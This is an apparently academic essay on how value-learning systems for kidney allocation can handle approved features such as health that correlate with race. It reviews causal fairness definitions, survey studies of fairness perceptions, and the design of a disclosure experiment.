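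The direction of the comparison can also change the size of an effect. In an earlier variation on the example, people added 0.4 for good health in group 0 but 0.2 in group 1. If access causes a 20-percentage-point difference in the rate of good health, the resulting effect is 0.08 using group 0's weight and 0.04 using group 1's.

### Lotteries and dominated policies

Satisfying both directions at once means that no patient's score would change on average if their group were reset either way. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that this requirement can rule out nearly every policy, even though it might seem the fairest. The kidney example shows why. A healthy patient in group 1 would also have been healthy with group 0's access, so healthy patients must score the same in both groups. An ill patient in group 0 would also have been ill with group 1's access, so ill patients must score the same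 in both groups too. But a third of group 1's ill patients would have been healthy with group 0's access, so an ill patient's score must equal one third of a healthy patient's score plus two thirds of an ill patient's score. This is possible only if healthy and ill patients all score the same, so the program would have to ignore health and choose patients by lottery.

Nilforoshan and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation of college admissions with 100,000 applicants, a third of them from a disadvantaged group. Race affected educational opportunities, which affected both academic preparation and test scores. The college saw only race and test scores and could admit half of the applicants. It accepted the effect of unequal opportunities on test scores through preparation, but rejected their direct effect. The only policies that met the definition admitted everyone with the same probability.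 If the college also knew applicants' ages, and age had no causal connection to race, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

The lottery result doesn't hold if race changed everyone's test score by the same amount, because the college could then use a different cutoff for each group. The numerical health example is such a case, since every patient in group 1 lost exactly 10 points to poor access. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare. Chiappa's method also avoids the lottery, by resetting everyone to a single baseline.

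Their more general result concerns policies that are strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that some other policy is better by the standards of every decision-maker under consideration. In the simulation, the decision-makers all wanted more graduates and differed only in how much extra value they placed on admitting the disadvantaged group. For each causal definition tested, another policy produced both more graduates and more diversity. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that this happens for almost every distribution of applicants under two conditions. The decision-makers must agree on which candidates are worth admitting and on how to rank candidates within each group. The value of admitting a candidate must also vary continuously, without large clusters of people at the same value.

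The kidney example fails the second condition, because health takes only two values. If the score depends on health alone, the correction for access still ranks all healthy patients ahead of ill ones, so no other policy could get more years of life from the same kidneys. A real program with a detailed measure of health could meet the condition, and the theorem would then be a serious warning.

Defenders of causal routes can reply that the theorem assumes people care only about results. It therefore doesn't apply to someone who thinks it wrong to penalize a patient for having received poor care, even if the penalty leads to better totals. But anyone who gives this reply has to tell members of group 1 that they will receive fewer transplants than they could have had, for the sake of a principle meant to protect them. Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather put a preference for diversity directly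 into the goal and look for the policy with the best consequences. That is close to Zilberstein and colleagues' proposal to ask people about results instead of patients.

### What it means to change someone's race

All these definitions compare a patient with a counterpart in another group. Nilforoshan and colleagues, citing Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, note that it is unclear what changing a person's race would involve. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by changing only what a decision-maker perceives, such as the name on a job application. This works for the direct route but cannot show how race affected a patient's health years before anyone drew up a waiting list.

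Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) illustrates the problem using the example of Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7. His white counterpart, Greg, might have the same average. Greg might instead have a 3.9 if we adjust for the racial gap at Jamal's school, or a 3.82 if we put Greg in a mostly white school nearby and adjust for the national gap. Each figure rests on real data, and the causal facts don't determine which one is fair to Jamal.

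The kidney correction has the same weakness. It compares group 1's access to care with group 0's, but it could draw group 0 from the same city or the whole country. The gap would be 0.09 if the local comparison attributed 10 points of the health difference to access, and 0.03 if the national one attributed 30.

A deeper objection is that race may not be separable from its social effects. If being Black in the United States partly consists in facing worse schools and worse medical care, then it makes little sense to ask what would happen if we changed a person's race but not the schools and medical care they face. A later essay in Phenomenal World (2020) argues that the line between direct and indirect effects of race is ambiguous until someone says what race is and what makes racial discrimination wrong.

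In the kidney example, a designer can meet part of this objection by asking how healthy a patient would have been with better access to care, instead of how healthy the same patient would have been as a member of group 0. The new question is about clinics and insurance, which governments can change and researchers can study, so it doesn't require a view about what race is. The designer still has to decide which of the many disadvantages that go with race to undo, and the causal graph doesn't determine which.

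*Disparate Causes* mainly argues that moral judgments come first and people draw the causal diagram to fit them. If the results match what we already thought was fair, the diagram has added nothing, and if they don't, we relabel the routes until they do. The essay calls the health Black people would have had in some counterfactual world "frankly irrelevant" to whether the actual inequality is unjust.

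This underrates how much a diagram can help people who have firm views about causes but none about numbers. Someone may be sure that poor access to care should not count against a patient and have no idea what gap between groups would be fair. Given the graph and the data, that conviction implies a score of 0.3 for an ill patient and a gap of 0.06 between groups. If the result looks wrong, people can reasonably revise either the conviction or the number, as they do with other moral principles.

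A value learner would still need to know which routes people reject, and it can't infer this from their approval of a feature. Participants in Freedman and colleagues' survey said that general health ought to count, but nobody asked them whether it should count equally when the illness came from age, bad luck or a lack of doctors. One participant in Keswani and colleagues' interviews did make such a distinction, about obesity. Approval of health as a factor is compatible with a gap of 0.12, 0.06 or 0.

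## The case for asking people again once they know of the correlation

When people say that health should count and that race should not, they are answering two separate questions, neither of which mentions that health might be correlated with race. They are like someone who asks a friend to find them a flat near work and far from the airport, without knowing that their new workplace is next to the airport. The friend can't tell from the two requests which one the person would give up, so the friend should call and ask instead of guessing.

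The other three answers all involve this kind of guess. Keeping health at its own effect assumes that people approved of it regardless of how it affects the groups. Parity assumes that their rejection of race extends to unequal results. Correcting for poor access to care assumes a view about causes. People might agree with any of these assumptions, but they haven't said so. The designer has seen the correlation in the data and can tell them about it.

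People's rejection of group already rules out the blind learner's extra weight on health, so that part of the problem doesn't require asking them again. Their answers leave open only the gap of 0.12 that remains without the extra weight.

First answers can also change as people think. While explaining their reasons, four of the 20 people whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had said that a patient's working hours should not count, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. Several others said they needed more information and might decide differently if they had it.

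### Predicting corrected judgments

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a method for predicting what people would judge if they were better informed. They borrow the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, who argued that most Americans lacked critical information about the death penalty and would find it unacceptable if they had it. Researchers can test such a claim by informing some people and comparing their views with other people's. The method for kidneys has five steps:

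1. Researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of a patient should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. They clarify the answers, merge duplicates and add features that ethicists have proposed. New respondents check the list, which leaves some features as relevant, some as irrelevant and some as controversial.
3. They construct pairs of patients in which relevant features conflict and ask who should get the kidney. Respondents can also choose to flip a coin.
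4. Machine learning fits a model to each person's choices, using the features that people consider relevant.
5. The researchers estimate how ignorance, confusion and bias affected the choices, and adjust the model to predict what the person would choose without them.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would measure ignorance by giving different respondents different amounts of information. If a judgment changes, and people agree that the information is relevant, the informed judgment is closer to their real values. They would measure confusion by describing patients with three, six or nine features. A weight that appears only with nine features may come from overload, but it could also be a sensible response to context. They argue that none of this imposes an outside standard, because people already criticize each other's moral judgments for being ignorant, confused or biased.

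When people reject a feature, the rule is to follow their stated view over their choices. Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020), in *AI Methods in Bioethics*, write that if people consistently say race should not count but their choices depend on it, researchers can change the model so that it ignores race. To catch bias that returns through other features, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest comparing a Black patient's chance of a kidney with that of a white patient whose other features are the same, and correcting the model for any difference.

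In the kidney example, this comparison would reveal the penalty of 0.2 in the past choices. But it would show no problem with the blind learner, which gives equally healthy patients the same score whatever their group. A comparison that ignored health would show the blind learner's whole gap of 0.153, but not that only 0.033 of it comes from the old penalty. The correction for ignorance is more useful here because respondents didn't know that health and group were correlated. Researchers can tell some of them about the correlation and see what changes.

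The model is meant to advise doctors. One surgeon described being woken at 3 a.m. with only a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. If the surgeon's choice differs from the model's prediction of the surgeon's corrected judgment, the surgeon has a reason to think again or consult someone.

### Considered judgments and informed observers

Philosophers have long given more weight to judgments that people make with knowledge of the facts. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) hoped to find moral principles by studying the judgments of competent judges. He described a competent judge as someone who knows the facts of the case, is willing to reconsider in light of new evidence and tries to allow for their own prejudices. He counted only judgments that a person makes after carefully inquiring into the facts, feels certain of and also holds at other times.

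Answers to kidney surveys often fall short of Rawls's standard for considered judgments. Rawls excluded hypothetical cases, and the patients in these surveys are imaginary. Respondents may also know everything relevant about two patients without knowing how a rule based on their choices would treat two groups. They need that information to choose a rule, even if they may not need it to choose between patients.

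Rawls later developed the approach into reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments. In the narrow form, people look for principles that fit their initial judgments, making only minor changes to those judgments. Fitting a value learner to a survey is similar, since the weights smooth out small inconsistencies in the first answers. In the wide form, people also consider rival principles, the arguments for them and background knowledge from fields such as economics and psychology. They may then revise any judgment, and even firm convictions, such as opposition to racial discrimination, are only "provisional fixed points." On this view, someone who learns of the correlation could reasonably revise either answer. They might decide that health should count for less, or that they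 object only to the direct use of race.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg draw more directly on ideal observer theory, according to which the morality of an act depends on whether fully informed, rational and impartial observers would disapprove of it. Full-information accounts of value similarly hold that a person's own good is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. A common objection is that humans cannot know how an all-knowing observer would react. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that other moral theories face many of the same worries and that we often do know how such an observer would react. The kidney case requires much less than omniscience, because people are missing only a few facts, which a survey can state in a paragraph.

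Predicting an informed judgment is still riskier than asking for one. If researchers inform a random half of their sample, they learn how much the information changes choices on average, but not which people in the other half would have changed their minds. A prediction about one surgeon is therefore less reliable than one about the public, and the surgeon is available to ask.

### Four questions for a second round

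The second round would first ask respondents whether health should still count, now that they know 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have another major illness. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest varying life expectancy independently of health, since some people may care about illness only because it shortens life.

The next question is whether health should be weighted only by its own effect. Most of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees liked the idea of weighting features but could not give exact weights, so it is better to ask people to choose between two patients. Suppose each year of waiting has a weight of 0.05, and an ill patient has waited seven years longer than a healthy one. The ill patient ranks first if health has a weight of 0.30, but second if the weight is 0.383. Researchers can explain where the higher weight comes from and ask which patient should get the kidney. Most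 people who reject group as a factor will presumably reject the higher weight too, so asking them is mainly a check.

A third question would test which causes of the correlation matter to respondents. They could compare two patients with the same illness and life expectancy, one of whom became ill through age and the other through lack of medical care. Keswani and colleagues found that some interviewees used a patient's smoking and drinking to predict how the patient would look after a new kidney, while others used these habits to hold the patient responsible for the past. People who care about responsibility have a reason to distinguish between causes that lead to the same outlook, while people who care only about future benefit don't.

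Finally, respondents would have to say how much benefit they would give up for a more equal result. Suppose there are 600 kidneys for 1,000 patients, and a transplant adds 15 years of life for a healthy patient and 10 for an ill one. Giving the kidneys to all 600 healthy patients adds 9,000 years, but group 0 gets 400 kidneys and group 1 gets 200. Giving each group 300 adds 8,500 years, because 100 ill patients in group 1 replace 100 healthy patients in group 0. People can then judge whether equal numbers are worth 500 years of life. With only 200 kidneys, each group could get 100 without any loss of years, since both have enough healthy patients, but the program would have to use group to choose among them.

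### What to do before the answers arrive

The program has to allocate kidneys in the meantime. Suppose the designer keeps open three readings of people's judgments: health is weighted by its own effect, health counts after a correction for group 1's poor access to care, or the groups must have equal average scores. A healthy patient in group 0 and an ill patient in group 1 both need a kidney, and the ill patient has waited five years longer, which adds 0.25 to their score.

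| Reading | Healthy patient, group 0 | Ill patient, group 1 | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health at its own effect | 0.50 | 0.45 | Healthy patient |
| Corrected for access to care | 0.50 | 0.55 | Ill patient |
| Equal average scores | 0.44 | 0.51 | Ill patient |

All three readings rank the healthy patient above the ill one when the difference in their waiting times is below 3.6 years, and the ill patient first when it is above 6 years. In between, the readings differ. The program can safely follow them where they agree, which is on about 91% of randomly chosen pairs if waiting times are spread evenly from 0 to 10 years in all four kinds of patient.

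For the other 9%, the designer could give each reading a probability and average the scores. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, in the order of the table, the healthy patient is ahead by 0.008. With 50%, 30% and 20%, the ill patient is ahead by 0.004. Averaging is a poor way to decide, because the result depends on small differences between probabilities that nobody has good grounds for.

It is better to leave such pairs to people, and the public seems to want this too. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 people, and 17 favored cautious use of AI with substantial human oversight. But a kidney does not stay usable for long, and the person on call may be a tired surgeon with biases. So a hospital committee could decide in advance how to treat pairs in the disputed range, or choose to settle them by lottery. If a doctor has to decide at night, the program should show the score under each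 reading and explain why the scores differ.

### Answers that change without new information

Asking again is useful only if people's answers mean something, and some answers change for no apparent reason. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, six of which were repeated in every session with the patients and features in a different order. In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyze.

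For each repeated pair, the researchers measured how often each person made their more common choice, so the lowest possible score was 50%. The average was at least 99% for three easy pairs but between 85.8% and 87.9% for three controversial ones. Only five people chose the same way every time on all six pairs. If each person has a fixed probability of making their usual choice, 17% to 20% of people would answer a controversial pair differently the second time, even if they had learned nothing in between.

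The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on about 74%. Some of the disagreement comes from the modeling itself, because even models trained on the choices of an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule agreed only 88% to 89% of the time.

Because of this instability, a second round needs a control group that answers twice without hearing of the correlation. Only change in the informed group beyond that seen in the control group is evidence that the information mattered. Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking difficult questions several times when the stakes are high. Some changes of mind are legitimate. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reflective equilibrium notes that people may modify an equilibrium as new elements arise in their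 thinking, but Boerstler and colleagues' participants had no new facts about the patients to respond to.

People were less consistent when their own weights put the two patients close together. This instability matters because the three readings also differ mainly on close calls, so the answers are least reliable where the program most needs them. This is a reason to ask general questions, such as whether poor access to care should count against a patient, as well as questions about pairs. Boerstler and colleagues did not test whether answers to such general questions are more stable.

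### Disclosures that steer the answer

People may also change their answers because of how they receive the information. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) gave participants random messages about what an AI had supposedly learned about their values, then asked them to choose between a patient with a longer life expectancy and one with more dependents.

In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, read the message and then faced the same ten choices again. The message had no detectable effect. In the second, with 322 people, the message came before any choices. Those who read that they cared more about life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient 56% of the time, compared with 45% in a group that got no message. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Messages about dependents had no clear effect.

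A third study, with 369 people, attributed some of the messages to "expert psychologists." When participants were told these experts had found that they cared more about life expectancy, they chose the patient expected to live longer 60% of the time, compared with 40% without a message, a highly significant difference. When the same message came from an AI, they chose that patient 45% of the time, which could easily be chance. So the evidence that AI feedback sways moral choices is weak, but the evidence for human experts is much stronger, at least for life expectancy. People's trust in AI may have changed since 2020.

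A disclosure should therefore give facts about the patients, not tell respondents what kind of person they are. "Your choices disadvantage group 1" is an assessment much like the ones in the experiment. The first study might also be a reason to let people make some choices before they learn of the correlation, since participants who chose first resisted the false message. But people who have settled into a rule may resist true information too.

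Even accurate wording can push people in one direction. In the kidney example, group 1 is three times as likely as group 0 to have another major illness and half as likely to be free of one. The first statement makes the difference sound larger. A survey could also say that ranking by health gives group 0 two thirds of the kidneys, or that it treats equally healthy patients alike. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope to learn how wording affects judgments well enough to predict what people would say after seeing both versions. A simpler precaution is to show everyone both, in random order, and to distrust any result that depends on the order. Researchers should also have good evidence for any causal claim they include, because telling people that group 1 is sicker due to poor medical care, for example, will probably affect their answers.

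### Disagreement among informed people

People who know all the facts may still disagree. Suppose that after the second round, 60% want health to count at its own effect and 40% want a correction for poor access to care. If the program follows the majority on each pair, an ill patient in group 1 must have waited six years longer than a healthy patient to rank equally. If it averages everyone's scores, the ill patient's score is 0.24 before waiting time is counted, and 5.2 more years of waiting are enough. An ill patient who has waited five and a half years longer therefore gets the kidney if the program averages scores, but not if it follows the majority. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that it is unclear which of several competing ways to combine people's models is best.

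The second round would still have been worthwhile, because it would have shown that the remaining dispute is about values, not facts that one side lacked. Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which selected people discuss a policy and try to reach agreement. An assembly could also choose the method for combining views if its members cannot agree on how health should count.

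## What people say when shown that an approved feature tracks race or sex

Researchers have asked people some of these questions, mostly about bail and loans. Their findings bear on which of three things people mean when they say that race should not count.

People who disavow race as a factor may mean that it is not a good reason for a decision. A program then respects their view if it never counts group membership for or against a patient, and the gap of 0.12 that comes from health is acceptable. They may instead reject race as a cause, meaning that patients should not lose priority because of how their race has affected their lives, for example by limiting their access to medical care. Or they may object to one group getting fewer kidneys than the other, whatever the explanation.

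People with these views should react differently to the same news. Someone who rejects race only as a reason should still approve of using health after learning that group 1 is sicker. Someone who rejects race as a cause will want to know why group 1 is sicker. Someone who objects to the pattern should approve of using health less after learning that it gives group 0 more of the kidneys, and might let the program use race to make the split more equal.

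Researchers could therefore distinguish the views by telling respondents about the correlation, the unequal results and the history behind them separately. In most existing surveys, respondents are told several of these at once or none.

### Features that cause more false alarms for one group

For the survey behind their 512 classifiers, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 200 crowd workers per dataset three yes-or-no questions about each feature. They asked whether using the feature is fair, whether it is fair if the feature makes predictions more accurate, and whether it is fair if the feature makes one group, such as African Americans, more likely than another to be falsely labeled high-risk.

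Compared with the plain question, approval was higher when the feature improved accuracy and significantly lower when it caused more false alarms for one group. The ranking of the features stayed much the same. For bail, workers' approval was highest for the current charge and the adult criminal record, lower for the juvenile record, and lowest for age, sex and race.

The drop in approval may reflect an objection to unequal results, but people who care only about good reasons could also object to the feature. A false alarm is a mistake about an individual, who may stay in jail because of it, and a feature that misleads more often about one group is a worse reason for decisions about its members. The kidney example is different because patients in group 1 really are ill, so lowering their priority on the basis of health involves no mistake about them. The question also didn't tell workers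 that the feature was correlated with race.

The method also made a drop likely. Each worker answered all three questions about a feature and could easily see what the researchers were varying. The researchers discarded the answers of workers who called a feature unfair at first but fair when it increased the disparity, or fair at first but unfair when it increased accuracy. This filter removed under 5% of workers, so it can't account for a large drop, but it makes the direction of the change less informative than its size.

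Some people who object to using race or gender in predictions accept it if it improves accuracy. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, by Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, cites an earlier survey of 100 workers by the same research group. Of those surveyed, 21% thought it fair to use race in predicting risk before trial, and 42% thought so if it made the predictions more accurate. For gender, the figures were 26% and 55%. So at least a fifth of the respondents rejected race at first but accepted it for the sake of accuracy. A survey with only the first question would not have distinguished their conditional objection from an absolute one.

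### What people consider when they judge a feature

Researchers can also learn what people object to by asking what they believe about a feature and seeing which beliefs go with calling it unfair. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) did this in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* with 576 people in the US: 196 crowd workers and 380 people from a panel that roughly matched the census. Participants rated the fairness of using ten kinds of information about defendants on a seven-point scale. They also rated how far each kind had eight properties. Two of these correspond closely to the disputed readings: whether belonging to a legally protected group can cause the feature, and whether using the feature can have negative effects on such groups.

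The researchers then estimated how each extra point on a property's scale relates to the odds that someone calls a feature fair. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds double with each point, and 1 means they don't change.

| Property of the feature | Odds ratio per point |
|---|---|
| Relevant to the decision | 2.47 |
| Causes the outcome | 1.29 |
| People can assess it reliably | 1.27 |
| The person can change it by choice | 1.18 |
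| Protected group membership can cause it | 1.03 (not significant) |
| Private | 0.95 |
| Its use harms protected groups | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Its use creates a vicious cycle | 0.84 |

Relevance matters far more than any other property. Once the model accounts for the other properties, neither a causal link to a protected group nor harm to such groups has a detectable effect. We would expect this if people reject race as a reason and judge other features by whether they are good reasons in their own right.

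The criminal record is a real example of an approved factor that tracks race. Plečko and Bareinboim imagined a court that rejects racial differences that arise from a defendant's record and current charge. Yet 94% of the crowd workers thought it fair to use a defendant's own record, 3% were neutral and 3% thought it unfair. About as many approved of using the current charge. But nobody told the workers how much either feature differs by race, so they may not have taken those differences into account.

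The two non-significant results also don't rule out a real effect. At the low end of the estimate's margin of error, moving from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" that a feature harms protected groups would halve the odds of calling it fair. Participants agreed very little about which features have these two properties, and vaguely held beliefs are unlikely to predict much. The vicious-cycle result suggests some concern for consequences, similar to Hellman's worry about compounding injustice, since moving across the whole scale cuts the odds of calling a feature fair by about two thirds.

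*The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains* (Albach, 2021) extended this work to six kinds of decision, with 2,157 crowd workers across several surveys. One of the six, fairly close to kidney allocation, involves a program that hospitals use to predict which patients will return, so that doctors can give them extra care. Participants judged whether it is fair to consider factors such as a patient's age, race, place of residence and history of major health conditions. A model trained on answers about one kind of decision could predict fairness judgments about another with around 80% accuracy, which suggests that people reason about hospitals much as they do about bail.

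In most cases, relevance alone predicted these judgments better than the other seven properties together. When Albach replaced relevance with the narrower claim that a feature makes decisions more accurate, that claim also usually predicted the judgments better than the other seven. Health would score well on accuracy if the aim is to predict who will live longest with a transplant.

But in the hospital case, relevance and accuracy were no longer better predictors than the other properties once Albach removed white respondents, who made up 68% of the sample. In the survey that asked about accuracy, the best predictor was then whether the feature causes the outcome. Black respondents were only 8% of the sample, so a survey like this gives little evidence of how members of a disadvantaged group, such as the Black patients affected in the kidney example, judge a medical program.

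### Telling people that a university reveals gender

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) came closer to the kidney case in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* by telling people about an actual correlation. Their 350 participants used a model's predictions to help judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers invented a gender and university for each applicant. They arranged the data so that women repaid less often and some women had attended women's colleges. One group of participants saw the applicants' gender, while the others saw only the university, which the model could use as a stand-in for gender.

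Each participant judged ten applicants, read a disclosure and then judged ten more. In the first ten, the model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay, and every disclosure gave these figures. Some participants who saw universities also got a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men. The rest read only a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies, with race and zip codes as the example.

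Participants rated the system's fairness across genders on a five-point scale before and after the disclosure. Some also saw each prediction explained by a chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant. The table shows how the ratings changed among participants who saw universities.

| | Told of the unequal predictions | Also told which universities women attend |
|---|---|---|
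| No explanations | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.42 |
| Explanations | −0.43 | −0.66 |

Learning about the correlation seems to add about 0.2 points to the fall, but each change has a standard error of about 0.1, so the difference between the columns could be chance in either row. Every group that learned about the correlation also learned about the unequal predictions, so we can't tell what effect learning about the correlation alone would have had.

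The disclosure also said that decision makers should follow the 80% rule, under which the acceptance rate of the disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the other group's. The model's ratio was about 65%. Some participants may have lowered their ratings because they had just read that the model broke a rule. Ranking kidney patients by health would also break the 80% rule, since group 1 would at first get transplants at half the rate of group 0.

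The biggest difference from the kidney example is that nobody in the experiment had first said an applicant's university should count, and women's colleges predicted late payment only because the researchers had built the data that way. Participants who objected could have been rejecting a bad reason, an effect of gender or an unequal result.

The participants' written comments show a risk in asking people to approve a model's weights. Before the disclosure, some participants who saw explanations wrote that applicants from women's colleges had not gone to a good college. They had inferred this from the model's penalty and then given it as a reason. If people were shown a value learner's inflated weight on health, they could come to approve of it in the same way.

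Changing people's opinion of the model did not reliably change their decisions. Among participants given no explanations, the full disclosure had no significant effect on the ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's. Among those given explanations, the disclosure raised that ratio by 0.16, but explanations alone had lowered it by 0.10. Participants given both did not make significantly fairer decisions than those given neither.

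### When ignoring race hurts Black defendants

In 2020, Nyarko and colleagues tested more directly whether people disavow race. They asked half of a representative sample of 1,009 US adults whether a tool that predicts a defendant's risk to the public before trial should consider race, and asked the other half about gender. With no further information, 90% preferred a tool that ignores race, including 76% who strongly preferred it. For gender, 65% preferred a tool that ignores it.

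Other participants first read a short argument that blindness can do harm. Those given the version about race read that police often arrest Black men for minor violations for which they let white men go, so three past arrests indicate less danger in a Black defendant than in a white one, and a tool that ignores race overestimates the risk that Black defendants pose. Their average preference for the blind tool was no longer distinguishable from zero. The same was true of people who read an argument that gender-blind tools overestimate the risk that women pose. Surveys of 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers found shifts of a similar size.

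Many people evidently don't treat blindness as an absolute rule. But the passage about race combines a history of unfair policing, a claim about accuracy and a prediction that Black defendants will fare worse, and any of these could have persuaded readers. Many of those who then preferred the race-specific tool wrote that it would predict better, while almost nobody wrote that it would release more Black defendants. The argument doesn't apply to the kidney example, where "other major illness" means the same thing in both groups.

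Another part of the experiment tested the effect of the tools' results alone. Participants learned that a race-blind tool would release 50% of Black and 50% of white defendants. The race-specific tool's release rates ranged from 30% of Black and 70% of white defendants to 70% of Black and 30% of white defendants, with the two rates always adding up to 100%. Support for the race-specific tool rose with the share of Black defendants it released, but never reached the level that the written argument had produced.

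This shows that people care who benefits, but it is not evidence that they want parity. The blind tool already released equal shares of both groups, so someone who wanted parity had no reason to prefer a race-specific tool that released more Black defendants than white ones. Testing whether people want parity would require a blind tool that releases unequal shares and a race-specific tool that releases equal ones.

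Harrison and colleagues (2020) ran that test, which Nyarko and colleagues summarize. Participants chose between an algorithm that ignored race but treated the groups unequally in some respect and one that used race to remove that inequality. They generally preferred the one that ignored race, even when it led to unequal accuracy or unequal chances of bail. But they were split when the other algorithm equalized false positive rates.

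The kidney program faces nearly the same choice: accept the gap of 0.12 or give group 1 a bonus that closes it. If people think about kidneys the way Harrison and colleagues' participants thought about bail, most would leave the gap. The even split over false positives fits the survey in which approval fell when a feature caused more false alarms. People seem more willing to compromise over race when doing so prevents mistakes about individuals than when it only evens out the totals. That would be a stronger objection to the blind learner, which mistakenly gives health too much weight, than to the gap of 0.12.

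People's stated reasons do not reliably predict how they will react. Nyarko and colleagues asked participants to choose between two objections to using race: that people should be treated as individuals, and that it could harm Black defendants. Only 25% of those who had read no argument chose the objection about harm. Yet even people who preferred the objection about individuals became more open to a race-specific tool after reading that a race-blind one could hurt Black defendants. Participants who had no information also gave almost the same answers as those who learned that a race-specific tool would release fewer Black defendants. When people say that race should not count, many may be imagining it counting against Black people. This partly supports defenders of parity who say that a bonus for group 1 need not conflict with what people meant.

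All these choices were hypothetical, and no participant decided what happened to an actual defendant or borrower. To check whether that mattered, Nyarko and colleagues showed some participants real data from Broward County and told only half of them that the study was real. The two halves gave similar answers, but neither was personally affected by the result.

### Political differences

How people react to unequal errors depends on their politics. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues compared very liberal and very conservative workers. The conservatives found the features fairer to begin with, and learning that a feature caused more false alarms for one group lowered approval much more among the liberals.

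Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) measured the initial difference between liberals and conservatives in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, a survey of 329 people in the US who rated eight features for bail decisions on a seven-point scale. The average rating rose by 0.236 points with each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative" on a five-point scale, so the two ends were almost a point apart. The difference was largest for juvenile offenses. It was 0.19 points per step for race and undetectable for gender.

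People across the political spectrum nevertheless ranked the features in almost the same order. A value learner could therefore learn from nearly any sample that an adult record is a better reason than a juvenile one. But the ranking doesn't show whether a feature is acceptable at all, because that depends on how high the ratings are.

The makeup of the sample matters even more once people learn of unequal results. Liberals were 51% of this survey's respondents but about 33% of the US public. As an invented example, suppose 70% of liberals and 35% of everyone else want a correction after learning that using health to allocate kidneys favors group 0. The sample would then favor the correction by 53% to 47%, while the public would oppose it by the same margin. Researchers can reweight the answers to match the public, but only if they ask respondents about their politics.

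Personal experience may matter too. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than others did, and juvenile misdemeanors 0.7 points lower. The survey doesn't establish whether the hearing changed their minds, but the difference is a reason to include people on the waiting list in any survey about kidneys. In Albach's surveys, by contrast, race, education and other demographic traits rarely predicted whether someone called a particular feature fair.

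### An experiment on approved factors

None of these studies took people who approved of a factor but rejected an attribute such as race or sex, told them only that the two are correlated, and asked whether the factor should still count. An experiment on kidney allocation could do this.

Researchers would first ask a large sample which attributes should count and keep the people who accept health and reject race. They would then randomly assign these people to seven groups. A control group would read something unrelated, such as how hospitals transport kidneys, because some answers change even without new information. The other six would learn that 60% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have another major illness. Three of these would also learn that ranking by health gives group 0 two thirds of the kidneys. Within each set of three, one group would hear nothing about the cause of the difference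 in illness, one would hear that it comes from age, and one that it comes from poor access to care.

The three views of race predict different changes in approval of health, compared with the control group.

| What participants learn | Race rejected as a reason | Race rejected as a cause | Unequal pattern rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correlation | No change | Depends on the cause they assume | Falls if they infer unequal results |
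| The correlation, due to age | No change | No change | Falls if they infer unequal results |
| The correlation, due to poor care | No change | Falls | Falls if they infer unequal results |
| The correlation and the unequal results | No change | Depends on the cause they assume | Falls |

Approval is a crude measure because someone may want health to count for less without dropping it. Participants should therefore also say how much longer an ill patient must have waited to rank equally with a healthy one. They would answer once with the ill patient in group 1 and the healthy patient in group 0, and once with the groups reversed. If the weights are those in the example and poor care causes half of the difference in health, the answers would be as follows.

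| Pair of patients | Race rejected as a reason | Race rejected as a cause | Unequal pattern rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill in group 1, healthy in group 0 | 6 years | 4 years | 3.6 years |
| Ill in group 0, healthy in group 1 | 6 years | 6 years | 8.4 years |

Real participants would have their own weights, but comparing the two pairs would still be informative. Equal answers suggest that a person objects only to using race as a reason. If the wait is shorter for the ill patient in group 1 but unchanged for the one in group 0, the person is probably allowing for poor care. If it is shorter for the first patient and longer for the second, the person is favoring group 1 whether its members are ill or healthy, as parity requires.

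Describing patients by race could make participants unusually careful. Half of them could instead choose between whole allocation rules, seeing how many kidneys and years of life each rule gives each group. The researchers could also include a medically irrelevant feature, such as a home address that reveals race. If approval of the address fell after the disclosure but approval of health did not, people would be distinguishing a stand-in from a factor they value for itself.

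The experiment would have to be larger than most of the earlier ones. It would need about 290 people per group, or roughly 2,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 80% to 70%. Goyal and colleagues had 45 to 69 people per group. With 60 per group, approval would have to fall by about 23 percentage points to give the same chance of detection.

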